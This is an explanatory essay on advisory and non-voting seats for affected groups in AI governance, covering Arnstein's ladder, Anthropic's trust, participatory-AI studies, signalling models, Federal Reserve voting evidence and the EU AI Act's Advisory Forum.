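# Advisory and Non-Voting Representation of Affected Groups in AI Governance Bodies

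## AI governance bodies, affected groups and the kinds of seat they are given

Advisory and non-voting representation gives people a formal role in a decision but not a full share in making it. Many organisations that govern artificial intelligence now use it. For example, a company may appoint a council of outside advisers on child safety, or a standards committee may let a consumer association attend and speak but not vote. City planning programmes used similar designs decades before AI developers did, and people have argued about them ever since. Supporters expect better-informed decisions, while critics suspect that the organisation mainly wants to appear to have listened. Either may be right about a particular body, so it is useful to ask of each one whether these seats change what the organisation decides.

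Suppose a company has built a chatbot feature that remembers earlier conversations, asks how yesterday's exam went and is available all night. In trials, adults like it, but some teenagers stay up talking to it and begin to confide in it instead of in their friends. The company can release the feature to everyone, restrict it to adults, change it or drop it. The people who meet to decide are probably a product manager, a lawyer, someone from the safety team and, if the matter looks serious enough, a few directors. A psychologist may have sent in an opinion some weeks earlier. The meeting includes no teenagers, and nobody attends as a parent.

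The teenagers are an *affected group*: people who bear the effects of an AI system or rule and do not control the decision about it. Their parents are also an affected group, though less directly. The psychologist is a *proxy representative*, an expert or organisation that speaks for an affected group although the group did not choose it. The psychologist may well know more about adolescent sleep than any teenager does, but teenagers cannot instruct the psychologist or choose a replacement if the psychologist gets something wrong. A *deciding body*, such as a company board, a regulator or a standards committee, makes decisions that take effect. An *advisory body* reaches conclusions that bind nobody, even if its members vote among themselves.

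*Influence* is the difference between the decision a body makes and the one it would have made without the representatives. If a company had already planned to check users' ages when its advisers recommended age checks, it can truthfully announce that it followed their advice, even though they had no influence. Advisers can also have influence when their main objection is rejected. For example, a company that meant to launch in March may instead launch in June, with a nightly time limit that nobody had proposed before the advisers spoke. Influence is much harder to document than attendance because nobody can observe the decision that would have been made without the representatives.

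### Votes, and what they bind

People discussing representation often confuse whether a member may vote with whether the body's vote is binding. The two can easily differ, as the chatbot case shows.

| Arrangement | May the member vote? | Does the body's vote bind anyone? | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer in a deciding body | No | Yes | A parents' association watches the directors discuss the release and speaks only if the chair invites it to |
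| Non-voting seat in a deciding body | No | Yes | The association argues against release at the table, and then the others vote |
| Vote in an advisory body | Yes | No | A youth council votes nine to two against release, and the company may release anyway |
| Limited vote in a deciding body | On listed matters only | Yes | The association votes on age limits but not on the launch itself |
| Full vote in a deciding body | Yes | Yes | The association votes on the launch like any other member, and may lose |

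Votes in an advisory body cause the most confusion. Members cast ballots and the minutes record a majority, so a press officer can accurately say that young people voted on the feature, but the result does not bind the company. A non-voting seat on the body that decides looks weaker than an advisory vote, yet its holder hears the other members' arguments and can answer them before they decide. The table also omits how many votes each group holds, and a member with one full vote among eleven loses whenever the other ten agree on the opposite position.

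### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known ranking of such arrangements comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, drew on three federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, where Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the final plan. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, which she called nonparticipation because officials use the meetings to win residents over or "cure" them. She classed the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) count as citizen power.

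Advisory seats belong to placation, the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder. She wrote that residents at this level have a voice and begin to have some influence, but that the ground rules "retain for the powerholders the continued right to decide". In one of her examples, members of the Model Cities planning committee could advise indefinitely, while officials judged whether the advice was legitimate or feasible.

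Arnstein's other example of placation, the fifth rung, is city authorities putting a few hand-picked poor residents on public bodies with real powers, such as a board of education, a police commission or a housing authority. She classed these seats as placation because the residents answered to no constituency and the traditional elite could outvote them. A vote alone is therefore not enough to raise a seat above the fifth rung. Advisory seats can rank much lower. Arnstein put rubber-stamp committees on the bottom rung, manipulation, citing urban renewal committees at whose meetings the officials advised the citizens.

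Arnstein's account of Philadelphia shows most clearly what moves people up her ladder of participation. Residents there threatened to mobilise against the city's application for Model Cities money, won time to read it, and rewrote the section on participation. Their organisation ended up with only five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, but it also had a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, which it used to pay its own organisers and planners, and no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had negotiated their differences. Arnstein classed this as partnership. In New Haven, residents of one neighbourhood went a rung further, with eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and all but one of those did so because of angry demands from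 residents.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a deliberately provocative simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, she wrote, and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The ladder also ranks participants' rights over a decision, which are an imperfect guide to their influence on the result. In one of her own examples, planners in Denver assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that the storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the programme switched to setting up credit institutions. This was consultation, a rung below placation, yet it changed the plan. Arnstein reported on programmes she knew and did not systematically compare outcomes across rungs, so the ladder cannot show how often consultation has this effect. It does show who has the right to decide,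 which is the first thing to establish about any AI governance body.

### Where decisions about AI safety are made

In late 2026, the decision to release a powerful AI system still falls mainly to the company that built it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about its structure for outsiders to check who holds which seat.

In ordinary American company law, only stockholders may elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) argued that this leaves out the general public, which has no contract with a company but is harmed if a powerful technology goes wrong, whereas customers, workers and suppliers can often bargain over the terms of their contracts. Anthropic therefore set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it special stock that elects directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023),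 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, set out a schedule under which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic has since announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined.

Formally, the Trust is far more than an advisory seat. It must see that Anthropic balances stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the company's prospectus, which repeats the point and names "those materially affected by our conduct". But Anthropic says that trustees are chosen for their expertise and that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five, who came from a policy research institute, two global health and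 development organisations, an AI alignment research centre and a charity group. By July 2026 there were four: the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank.

The trustees are proxy representatives with a great deal of power. Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust include no reserved place for users, parents, displaced workers or any other affected group. The 2023 redesign did reserve one board seat for investors, so that the board would always hear their perspective directly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh the public's interests against profit, but as the company has pointed out, this legal form does not make them answerable to the public.

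The Trust is also unlikely to see the chatbot feature, because Anthropic expected it to focus on extreme events and long-range risks and to stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy. A worry about teenagers' sleep would more likely stop with management or, at most, the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, as the committee's two members when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

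The share structure in the filing includes a class of stock for staff other than the founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* described this stock as carrying votes on limited matters and no economic rights. It gives staff a limited vote in the sense used in the table, but they cast it as shareholders, and it puts no employee on the board.

Other developers may fill their boards differently from Anthropic. OpenAI also consults a council of experts on well-being, whose role is only advisory. Public bodies make a growing share of the rules. In the European Union, the European Commission and national authorities enforce the AI Act with advice from the Advisory Forum, a body of outside organisations. JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, writes technical standards to support the Act and hears from some organisations that have no vote.

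Most governments have no working mechanism for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is based on a common survey about public policy between November 2023 and September 2025, answered by researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions. Seventy-three had a national AI policy or an equivalent, but only 36, or 27%, had such a mechanism. At most, then, 27% gave affected groups representation with power, since these mechanisms need not include a vote and civil society organisations often stand in for the affected groups themselves. The figure also excludes anything governments have set up since September 2025.

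### What participation looks like in practice

Much of the contact between AI developers and affected people happens well below board level, in workshops, interviews and product tests. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, used a widely repeated finding about 80 "participatory AI initiatives" to argue that the vast majority of such efforts consult people on narrow details and give them no real decision-making power.

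The number and the finding match those in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 80 research articles rather than 80 systems in use. The researchers searched a large computing library and the main AI conferences for papers that reported designing an AI system with participatory methods. Two of them coded every paper by why the project involved people, what was open to discussion, who took part and in what form. They placed each answer on a scale from consulting people, through including and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. The researchers also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

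All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Eight let them contribute to the model itself, for example to its features or to the threshold at which it makes a decision, and eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. In 74 projects, the leaders chose the participants. Three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so once. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought this was better than nothing.

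Delgado and colleagues found that some projects replaced participants altogether with human or algorithmic stand-ins. In one project, selected participants trained models that then made decisions in their place. These models are a new kind of proxy representative, and there is a sensible practical reason for using them, since people cannot vote many times a day on where to send resources.

No project allowed participants to conclude that AI was the wrong tool, but the search guaranteed this result, since a project that had dropped AI would not have counted as an AI project. On the other hand, the sample probably makes the field look more participatory than it is, because these teams had set out to be participatory and wrote papers about it.

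Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied commercial practice, which is harder to observe, in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and civil society groups, to find out why each recommended involving stakeholders. One reason, given by 26 of the 29, was to rebalance decision power towards the people a system affects. They then surveyed 130 people who build AI systems, mostly about one specific system each, and interviewed ten of them.

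The developers had other reasons. Understanding stakeholders' needs came first, at 58%, and the interviews suggest that this mostly meant finding out what customers would buy. Giving agency to the people affected was a reason for 11%. The gap is widest for people who never touch the product:

| Group | Developers who said their system affects it | Developers who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% |
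| General public | 28% | 4% |

The guidance documents justify giving a group a seat solely on the ground that the system affects it. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference for users, affected non-users or the public.

Late timing also limited outsiders' involvement. Eight of the ten interviewees said that outsiders came in mostly at late stages, when there was something to show them, and none had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or others it affected. The study is limited by its sample. The researchers recruited largely through an online panel, the interviewees volunteered, and the respondents were AI developers of every kind, few of whom are likely to have sat on a safety committee at a leading laboratory. But people who volunteer to discuss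 stakeholder involvement probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the study may overstate how much developers involve outsiders.

One interviewee, a developer, had been close to the chatbot company's situation. The developer had found significant risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management. The developer said management was interested in the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

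## How advice without a vote can change a decision

Suppose a board of eleven directors is about to approve the chatbot feature by six votes to five, and a parents' association with a non-voting seat sides with the five. The motion still passes six to five. A non-voting member can never turn a losing side into a winning one by joining it, so it scores zero on the standard measures of voting power, which a later section covers.

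The association therefore has to influence the directors before they vote. It can give them new information, make an argument they have to answer, tell the public when they refuse its advice, or withhold cooperation the company needs. Each method can work, but each fails under identifiable conditions.

### Advice that nobody can check

Advisers often know things that decision-makers do not, but they usually have interests of their own, and the decision-makers know it. The standard account of this problem is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, an informed adviser sends a message to an uninformed decision-maker, who then takes an action that affects both. Sending the message carries no penalty, and the decision-maker cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports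 only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem stands.

In the chatbot case, let θ be the restriction that the facts about teenagers would justify, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete ban for minors). The association knows θ, but the directors do not and regard every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The directors choose a restriction *a* and want it to equal θ, so their loss is (*a* − θ)². The parents are more cautious and want it to equal θ + *b*, so their loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)². Both sides know *b*, which measures how far their interests differ.

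Directors who hear nothing choose 0.5, the middle of the range. Their expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now set *b* at 0.1. The association cannot simply report θ. If the directors believed every report, the association would add 0.1 to the true figure and get exactly the restriction it wanted. The directors would expect this and subtract 0.1, the association would add more, and its figures would soon mean nothing. A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the association says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some value *x*. After "low" the directors choose the middle of the lower interval, *x*/2, and after "high" they choose the middle of the upper one, (1 + *x*)/2. The association has no reason to lie only if, when θ is exactly *x*, it likes the two decisions equally. Its ideal restriction, *x* + *b*, must then lie halfway between them:

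*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1 the dividing line is 0.3, so the association can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The directors respond with 0.15 or 0.65, respectively. If the true value is 0.25, for example, the parents would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so they truthfully say "below 0.3". The average squared error within an interval is its length squared, divided by 12. Weighting each interval by its probability gives an expected loss of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is more than 60% lower than if the directors had no information.

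A third message would not be credible here. Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, and three intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if *b* is less than 1/12. The same arithmetic gives the best result for other differences of interest:

| Difference of interest (*b*) | Messages the adviser can credibly distinguish | Directors' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
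| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so the advice conveys nothing | 0.083 |

Advice alone is therefore least effective when a group's interests differ most from the company's. This is a problem for advisory seats, because a group whose interests match the company's has little need of one. Arnstein's example of the Denver shoppers belongs at the favourable end of the table, since the planners wanted to help the residents but had misunderstood how. Parents who object to their teenagers' late-night use are less likely to persuade a company that expects to earn a good deal from it.

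The intervals are also unequal, which advisers might find useful. At *b* = 0.1, a report of "low" narrows the truth to less than a third of the range, while "high" leaves more than two thirds open. A group that everyone knows to be cautious therefore conveys more when it reports that a product is fairly safe than when it gives a warning, but it loses this advantage if it objects to everything.

These figures are the best the two sides can achieve. A worse outcome is always possible in the model, in which the directors ignore whatever the association tells them, so the association has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the directors are then right to ignore it. An advisory council can settle into this pattern without anyone acting in bad faith.

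The example also shows that a decision-maker can do better by handing the decision to the adviser than by keeping it. If the directors let the association set the restriction, it would choose θ + 0.1, and their loss would be 0.1², or 0.01. That is about a third of their loss when they take advice and keep the decision. Even at *b* = 0.25, where advice is worthless, their loss is about 0.063 if they hand over the decision and 0.083 if they decide alone. They do better by keeping control only when *b* exceeds roughly 0.29. This result assumes that the association knows everything relevant and the directors know nothing, which is rarely true of a product the directors have spent a year building.

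The association's incentive to exaggerate also hurts the association itself. Its expected loss at *b* = 0.1 is about 0.041, but would be only 0.01 if the directors could trust an exact report. Advisers who return every month can partly protect themselves by building a reputation for accuracy, which the simple model leaves out because it covers a single meeting. They can also bring proof, which works faster than building a reputation.

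### Evidence that others can check

Directors need much less trust to accept forty dated conversation logs, shown with the teenagers' permission, than to accept a parent's word that the feature is harmful. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models this kind of situation with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. The salesman wants to sell as much as possible, so his interests differ sharply from the buyer's, but in every reasonable equilibrium he discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

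The argument works by unravelling. Suppose the association has surveyed some families and the directors know that it holds the results. If the results show severe harm, the association will certainly disclose them, so the directors will conclude that any results it withholds show something milder. An association with moderately bad results then does better to disclose them too, since the directors would otherwise assume they were milder still. The same reasoning applies to each milder set of results in turn, until only an association that found no harm has nothing to gain from disclosure.

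This argument holds whatever the size of *b*, as long as the association always prefers more restriction to less and the directors treat any missing evidence as unfavourable to its case. An association with *b* = 0.5 can still lead the directors to the right decision, even though they would learn nothing from its unsupported claims. For groups whose interests differ greatly from the company's, being able to document incidents is more useful than extra speaking time.

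Milgrom made clear that the result assumes the buyer can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, studied the case where the listener is unsure whether the speaker has any evidence. Some information then always stays hidden, because a speaker with bad news can keep quiet and appear to have no news.

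Suppose the directors think the feature is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and the association's survey has a four in five chance of giving a clear answer. The association reveals harm but keeps quiet about safety. When it is silent, the directors should put the chance of harm at one in six, although the association may know that the feature is safe. If the survey has only a one in five chance of giving a clear answer, they should put the chance of harm at 44% after silence, close to the 50% they started with. A poorly funded association will often be in this second position, so its silence should not reassure the directors, though it may well do so.

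Limited attention also weakens the result. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. A board with twenty minutes for the item may look at only three conversation logs from a file of two hundred. Sensible directors know that the association picked the worst three, and give them less weight for that reason. They can infer that none of the other 197 is more alarming, but not how common the problem is. A count of incidents, made by an agreed method, would help them more.

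Most real advice falls between proof and talk that carries no penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models this middle ground, where speakers can misstate the facts but are penalised for it. Examples include a psychologist who would lose professional standing for inventing a statistic and a consumer group that depends on journalists' trust.

Claims about AI systems are often harder to verify than a salesman's claims about his goods, because the company usually holds the logs. Unravelling can work against the company here, since advisers may reasonably assume that any trial data it refuses to show them is unfavourable. But while Milgrom's buyer could respond to withheld information by buying less, an adviser without a vote has to persuade somebody else to respond.

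### Arguments that voters have to answer

Listeners can accept some contributions without trusting the speaker, because they can check the reasoning themselves. Suppose the company plans a nightly limit of one hour, and the association points out that the counter resets at midnight, so a teenager who starts at eleven can talk for two hours without a break. The directors can see that this is a flaw even if they think the parents are far too cautious.

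Such an argument works only if enough voters would change their minds once they understood it. The association needs to persuade one director if the board is six to five against it, and four if the board is nine to two against it. The argument fails if voters don't have to answer it, or if they already understood the point and want something else. Many objections to AI products face this last problem. A director may accept that some teenagers will sleep less and still consider the revenue worth it.

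The US central bank provides unusually good evidence on what happens when people may argue but not vote. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets the country's main short-term interest rate. The presidents of all twelve regional Reserve Banks attend the committee's meetings and join the discussion, but only five vote at a time. New York always has a vote, while the other eleven banks share four votes in a yearly rotation that Congress set in 1942. Because the rotation does not depend on current economic conditions, researchers can compare the same presidents with and without a vote.

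Janet Yellen, who chaired the committee from 2014 to 2018, described the chair's job as finding a consensus. If that consensus included the non-voting presidents, a district's problems would count equally whether or not its president was voting that year. In *Do the Voting Rights of Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Matter?*, Fos and Xu (2024) tested this on 472 meetings between 1969 and 2019. In periods when inflation differed substantially between districts, a typical rise (one standard deviation) in the voting districts' inflation predicted an interest rate 0.10 to 0.13 percentage points higher. Inflation in the non-voting districts had no detectable effect.

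Fos and Xu found one possible reason in the meeting transcripts. Participants were 20% more likely to mention a district when its president had a vote, and the governors, the committee's permanent voters from Washington, were more positive towards voting presidents. They estimate that counting all districts equally would have raised the rate by 0.36 percentage points in 2000–2005.

Fos and Xu (2025), in *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?*, found the same pattern with unemployment as with inflation. In another version of the paper, they traced the effect to 130 of the 472 meetings, those where the interest rate was a relevant policy tool, the districts differed widely in inflation, and the vote was unanimous. A vote can matter even when nobody dissents, because the outcome that all the voters can accept depends on who the voters are. Someone reading the minutes of such a meeting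 would have no reason to think that a missing vote had put anyone at a disadvantage.

Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser (2021), in a working paper for the European Central Bank, studied the presidents' public speeches and their contributions to meetings. Their results suggest that having a vote makes presidents more involved, and contradict the idea that those without one argue harder to make up for its loss. People with a non-voting seat may therefore prepare and speak less, which would lower their influence further.

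The comparison is limited, partly because Reserve Bank presidents are hardly an affected group. Much of the information about inflation in their districts is also available to the other members, so a non-voting president can tell them little they don't already know. The studies measure only the influence of local conditions, so they would not detect a non-voter who changed colleagues' minds with an argument about the national economy. One could even argue that the non-voters behave properly and the voters give their own districts too much weight, since the committee is supposed to set policy for the whole country.

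Still, these presidents have expert staff and standing as colleagues, and they will all vote again within a few years. A parents' association at an AI company has none of these advantages. If the right to speak gives the presidents' districts so little influence over the decision, an outside group should be wary of relying on that right alone.

### Publicity

The directors may understand the advice perfectly well and still prefer to ignore it. They may think again if ignoring it could become public. Let *G* be what the company gains by ignoring the advice, *C* the damage it would suffer if outsiders learned that it had done so, and *p* the probability that they find out. Publicity changes a self-interested company's decision only if

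*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose releasing the feature in March instead of June is worth $2 million, and a story about the ignored warning would cost the company $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected cost is $1 million and the company releases in March. If the chance is 30%, the expected cost is $3 million and waiting is cheaper, even though the advisers have told the directors nothing new in either case.

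*C* includes only the damage that the advice itself adds. If the feature turns out to harm teenagers, the company will face angry parents whether or not it had an advisory council. But if the council warned against the feature, going ahead looks closer to recklessness than to a mistake. This can add serious damage, but only if customers, regulators or courts care that the company was warned. Where management responds mainly to bad press, as at the company that Kallina and colleagues' interviewee described, advisers have very little leverage unless they can cause some.

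A confidentiality agreement can bring *p* close to zero. So can advisers' own caution, because an adviser who goes to a newspaper may lose the seat and the future influence that comes with it. Directors who understand this will not take an unspoken threat of exposure very seriously. An adviser with a secure term and a right to publish is in a stronger position, because exposure is then an ordinary event rather than a personal betrayal. A later section describes OpenAI's dealings with its council on well-being, which are an example of publicity having an effect.

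If advice will be published, the company can avoid embarrassment by not asking for it, or by asking people who are unlikely to object. The more damage a published warning can do, the more tempting this is. Publicity therefore works best when the company cannot easily abolish the council or choose its members to suit itself.

A company can also gain good publicity from having advisers, whatever it does with their advice. *Companies look better when workers have a say* (2021) reports a study led by James Westphal, a business professor at the University of Michigan. He surveyed chief executives and other top managers at 181 companies that had announced programmes inviting people to take part in strategic decisions. The participants' input seldom shaped those decisions, yet the announcements improved the companies' image. A company can therefore benefit as soon as it announces a council, while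 ignoring the council's advice hurts its image only if somebody later compares the advice with the decision, which few outsiders are able to do.

### Cooperation and the sense of being heard

Some groups have something the decision-maker needs. A hospital that installs an AI system to spot sepsis depends on nurses to enter readings and act on the alarms. If the nurses think the system is dangerous and work around it, the hospital has wasted its money. Their representative can be influential without a vote, provided that the nurses can act together and that their refusal would harm the hospital more than the change they want. The Philadelphia residents Arnstein described met both conditions.

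The route fails when the decision-maker can replace the group, when its members cannot coordinate, or when they have nothing to withhold. Teenagers could all stop using the chatbot, but each enjoys it and nobody is organising them. People who never use a system have even less leverage. For example, a job applicant screened out by an AI tool has no subscription to cancel. This may help explain why the developers in Kallina and colleagues' survey seldom involved affected people who were not users.

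Reserve Bank presidents have similar leverage, though they exercise it more by acting independently than by refusing. Each Reserve Bank lends to banks in its district through the discount window. Fos and Xu cite their work with Tommaso Tamburelli, which found that Reserve Banks reduce this lending when their districts have high inflation and their presidents have no vote. The presidents cannot raise the national rate, so they tighten credit in their own districts. Most holders of non-voting seats have no such power outside the meeting.

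A decision-maker can sometimes win a group's cooperation by hearing its views, without making a concession. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested a version of this in 1990 with students who were about to be given a target for a task. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the target, some only after being told it was set, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did. The students' sense of control over the target explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

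The students who spoke late may still have hoped to change the target. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites earlier research in which people who spoke after a decision often believed they might still affect it. To study such beliefs directly, Hildreth and colleagues asked 129 students to think of unusual uses for a cardboard box. Half of those present would win $5 for creativity. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win, while the experimenter told the others that there was no time for this and asked them to write about their hometowns.

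The students who had argued their case expected to do better than the rest. Their expectations averaged 0.21 on a standardised scale, compared with −0.30 for the others, a gap of about six tenths of a standard deviation. Half of those present would win regardless, so a chance to speak could not improve everyone's chances. Over two experiments, Hildreth and colleagues found that this optimism accounted for only part of the effect of speaking on perceived fairness. In the first experiment, expectations of winning had almost no correlation with how fair the students thought the procedure was (0.035).

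The effect also occurs when people have more than $5 at stake. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviewed three decades of research and found it in courts, policing, tax and workplaces across many countries. In the 1980s, New Jersey required people with small car-accident claims to go through a non-binding arbitration hearing, hoping to save time. Private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%, because the parties preferred a hearing. Both sides rated telling their story as more important than winning or saving money. In similar programmes in nine federal courts, people's decisions to accept an arbitrator's award depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was (standardised coefficient 0.47) than on the size of the award (0.20).

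One may read these results as good news for advisory seats. Many psychologists think a hearing shows people that those in authority respect them and regard them as full members of the group. If so, being heard has value in itself, and a youth council with no influence may still give its members something they reasonably want. It would be condescending to treat them as dupes because they are satisfied.

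The same results also mean that a powerless seat can lead people to accept a decision they have good reason to oppose. MacCoun describes a case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but one feared that his client would reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. An AI company could do much the same by consulting a youth council the week before a launch it does not intend to change. In a review of 45 studies that MacCoun cites, fair procedure mattered most to people who had done badly out of the decision, and these people are the most likely to have grounds for complaint.

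Both readings can be right, and which one fits a particular case depends mostly on what the participants believe. If the company tells the council that the launch date is fixed and the members still value the discussion, nobody has misled them. If they leave thinking that the date was open, some of their goodwill is based on a mistake. MacCoun suggests that researchers compare people's beliefs about a procedure with how the decision was actually made, which they can do without first settling whether the decision was just. The timing of the questions also matters. In one study that he discusses, people who did not yet know the outcome preferred the procedure that seemed likely to get them what they wanted. Once they knew it, they judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. A company that surveys its advisers only after the launch will therefore learn mostly about how well they felt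 treated and little about their influence on the decision.

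## Who chooses the representatives and to whom they answer

The parents' association in the chatbot example speaks for parents who may never have heard of it. If its fifty members all live in one prosperous suburb, the directors can fairly ask why they should treat its view as that of parents in general. Other parents can ask the same, and they may also want to know how to replace the association as their representative.

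A representative has a *mandate* when a group has authorised them to speak for it and can instruct or replace them. How closely a representative meets this definition depends largely on who chose them.

### Four ways to fill a seat

The simplest method is for the decision-maker to appoint the members, which usually gives them no mandate to represent anyone. Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, established in 2019, works this way. Under the *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* from ISED, the country's innovation ministry, the minister appoints members for two years, can renew them for two more, and picks the co-chairs. Ordinary members serve as volunteers and "may not represent their firms, organizations or professional affiliations". The ministry must approve the council's reports before publication, so the public may never see advice that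 the ministry dislikes.

The ban on representing an organisation protects the council from lobbying, but it also prevents members from having a mandate to speak for one. Canadian Manufacturing's *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers demands a seat* reports that the machinists' union wanted its workers represented on this council. Under the terms above, a machinist with an ordinary seat could describe how automation affects factory work but could not speak for the union.

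With nomination, the decision-maker usually picks the organisations and each organisation picks a person. Canada's Tripartite Advisory Council, which deals with labour policy in general, has three union leaders and three heads of employers' groups. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Government of Canada creates new Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026) explains that members take part on behalf of their organisations, but their opinions are not official positions unless they say so. Members can therefore offer tentative views without asking their executive committees first. But a worker who hears that the union conceded a point cannot tell whether the union or its president made that decision.

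An organisation can normally replace its representative, though the decision-maker may keep a veto. When the European Commission sought members for an expert group on political advertising, it reserved the right to refuse an organisation's nominee and ask for another.

Election by the affected group gives the strongest mandate, because voters can remove a representative who disappoints them. But an election needs a list of voters, and often there is no list of the people an AI system affects. An employer can list its employees, but nobody can list the job applicants whom a screening tool will reject next year. A chatbot company knows its account holders, but not the parents of its teenage users. Elections also favour majorities. If a chatbot feature seriously harms 5% of teenage users, and all teenage users elect one representative, the harmed users will lose whenever the others want something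 different.

Random selection, the method courts use for juries, makes it hard for a company to pack a panel with allies. Because no one chooses the members, they owe their places to no one, but they also have no mandate. Small panels also tend to miss small groups. Twelve teenagers drawn at random have a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, chance of including at least one of the harmed 5%. Raising the chance to 90% takes 45 teenagers. These figures assume that everyone accepts the invitation, and the teenagers who are struggling most may well be the most likely to decline.

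The usual arrangements for removal and reporting follow from the method:

| Method | Who can remove the representative | What the group learns of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the decision-maker | The decision-maker, at the latest by not renewing the term | Whatever the decision-maker publishes |
| Nomination by an organisation | The organisation | What the organisation tells its members; non-members may hear nothing |
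| Election by the group | The voters, at the next election or earlier if the rules allow a recall | Usually more, since anyone who wants re-election has a reason to report |
| Random selection | The organiser, normally only for misconduct | What the panel publishes at the end |

Confidentiality rules, which the next section covers, can stop even an elected representative from reporting back.

### The European Union's Advisory Forum

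The European Commission appoints the members of the EU's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national government representatives. The legal text, on the Commission's *Article 67* page, requires it to choose from among "stakeholders with recognised expertise in the field of AI" and to include a balanced selection from industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, civil society and academia. The Commission must also balance commercial against non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, smaller firms against others. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent places.

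This rule balances types of organisation, but affected groups are not one of those types. The Commission could satisfy it without including any unions, patients' associations or minority organisations, as long as enough universities and charities took part. Requiring recognised expertise makes sense for a body that gives technical advice, but it excludes most people whose only experience of AI is being refused a loan by an AI system.

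The call for members closed in September 2025. In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals complained about the delay to the head of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act. The signatories included the European Disability Forum, the European Network Against Racism and the consumer organisation BEUC. In their letter, reproduced in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, they wrote that several requests for a timeline had produced too little information. They added that the AI Office and the AI Board were meanwhile discussing prohibited uses, high-risk systems and fundamental rights mainly between themselves.

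The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which coordinated the letter, added in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that discussion of the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, had been limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives.

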